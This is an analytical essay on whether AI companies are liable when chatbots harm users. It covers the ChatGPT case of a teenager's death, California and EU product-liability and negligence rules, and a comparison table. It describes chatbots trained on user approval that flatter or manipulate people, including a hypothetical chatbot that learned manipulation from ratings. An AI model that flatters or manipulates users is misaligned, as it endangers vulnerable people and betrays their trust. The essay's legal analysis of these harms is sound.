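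OpenAI denied responsibility in its response that November. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to sources of help more than 100 times, and blamed his death partly on "unforeseeable use" of the product. No court had yet decided which account was true. The flattering update of April 2025 played no part, since Adam died about two weeks before its release.

The family's main claims ask different things about what OpenAI foresaw.

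In a *design defect* claim, California courts ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether the risks of its design outweighed the benefits. Under the second test, once the family shows that the design helped cause the harm, the company has to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. The family doesn't have to show that OpenAI knew of the danger. Foresight still matters, because a maker is liable only for harm from uses that it intended or could reasonably foresee.

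That explains why OpenAI called the use unforeseeable. It would be hard to argue that nobody could foresee distressed people confiding in a chatbot, since OpenAI's staff had watched it happen with Replika in 2020 and the company had studied ChatGPT's emotional effects before Adam died. But the court has to consider how Adam used ChatGPT, and even if that use was foreseeable, this doesn't show that the design caused his death.

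A *failure to warn* claim depends more on knowledge. Under California's strict version, the family must show that the risk was known, or that the company could have known of it from generally accepted science at the time. They must also show that ordinary users wouldn't have recognised the risk and that the lack of a warning contributed to the harm. When Adam used ChatGPT, there was already public evidence that chatbots trained on approval flatter people. But the evidence that they could endanger a vulnerable user came mostly from simulations, and a court might not consider those results generally accepted science.

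To decide whether a company was negligent, courts compare its conduct with what a reasonably careful company would have done. The company needn't have foreseen the particular victim or the exact conversation, as long as the general kind of harm was foreseeable. This kind of negligence is easier to prove than negligence under the *Model Penal Code*.

Intention matters most for punitive damages, which are added to the family's compensation to punish the company. California allows them for intended injury or for despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. The amended complaint could therefore raise the amount at stake, but the family could win compensation without proving either intent or conscious disregard.

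All the product claims assume that a chatbot counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let similar claims proceed against Character Technologies, which makes companion chatbots, as far as they concerned the design of its app. The judge didn't decide whether the claims were true. Since January 2026, a California law has barred companies from escaping liability by arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

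European product law is moving in the same direction. A revised directive on defective products covers software and medically recognised psychological harm. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and injured people needn't prove fault. But a company can generally defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, so liability can still depend on whether the defect was foreseeable.

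### Aim, knowledge or effect

The table shows how these rules would treat a chatbot that learned to manipulate its users from their ratings, against its makers' wishes.

| Rule | What it mainly depends on | Would it cover this chatbot? |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's threshold | How much harm someone could do by misusing the model | Only if the skill were also great enough for large-scale misuse |
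| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | A manipulative technique, then its effect | Probably, if the harm is significant and courts follow the guidelines |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Exploiting a listed vulnerability, then the effect | Yes, for users in those groups who suffer significant harm |
| Code of practice | Risk on a large scale | The developer must assess it, whatever it intended |
| Design defect | The product's safety in foreseeable use | Yes, if the design caused the injury |
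| Failure to warn | What the company knew or could have known | Increasingly, as research accumulates |
| Negligence | What a careful company would have foreseen and done | Yes, if the company took too little care and this caused the injury |
| Punitive damages | Aim, or conscious disregard of danger | Only if people at the company knew and went ahead |

None of these rules requires proof that the company wanted to manipulate anyone, though the word "purposefully" leaves some doubt about the first European ban. The way developers work provides a good argument for dropping intention altogether. A company can pick the version of a model that users return to most, never ask why they return, and end up with a manipulative product without intending to. If a rule depended on intention, the company would benefit from not asking. Victims would also have to search the company's files for proof of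 intention, even when one person knew of the danger, another chose the training reward and a third approved the launch.

However, a harmful effect alone is weak evidence that anyone did wrong. Persuasion that respects people's reasoning can still end badly, and with hundreds of millions of users, some will come to harm after almost any advice. A company that had to pay for every such outcome might train its models to avoid giving any advice, including arguments that help people stop believing conspiracy theories. Knobe's participants were much more likely to call a side effect intentional when it was harmful, and judges and jurors may be just as ready to decide in hindsight that a company should have foreseen the harm.

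Rules that don't require intention can still keep the distinction Franklin and colleagues drew between a pattern and an accident. A regulator can establish a pattern by testing whether a model gives worse advice to people who are easier to influence, without having to guess what its makers were thinking.

Intention should affect how severely a company is punished, but not whether it must test for manipulation, fix it and compensate the people it hurts. The AI Act already comes close to this, since intention affects the size of the fine more than whether there was a breach. Companies would still need protection from liability for harms that no competent developer could have discovered, but they should be liable for harms they could have found by looking, whether or not they looked.
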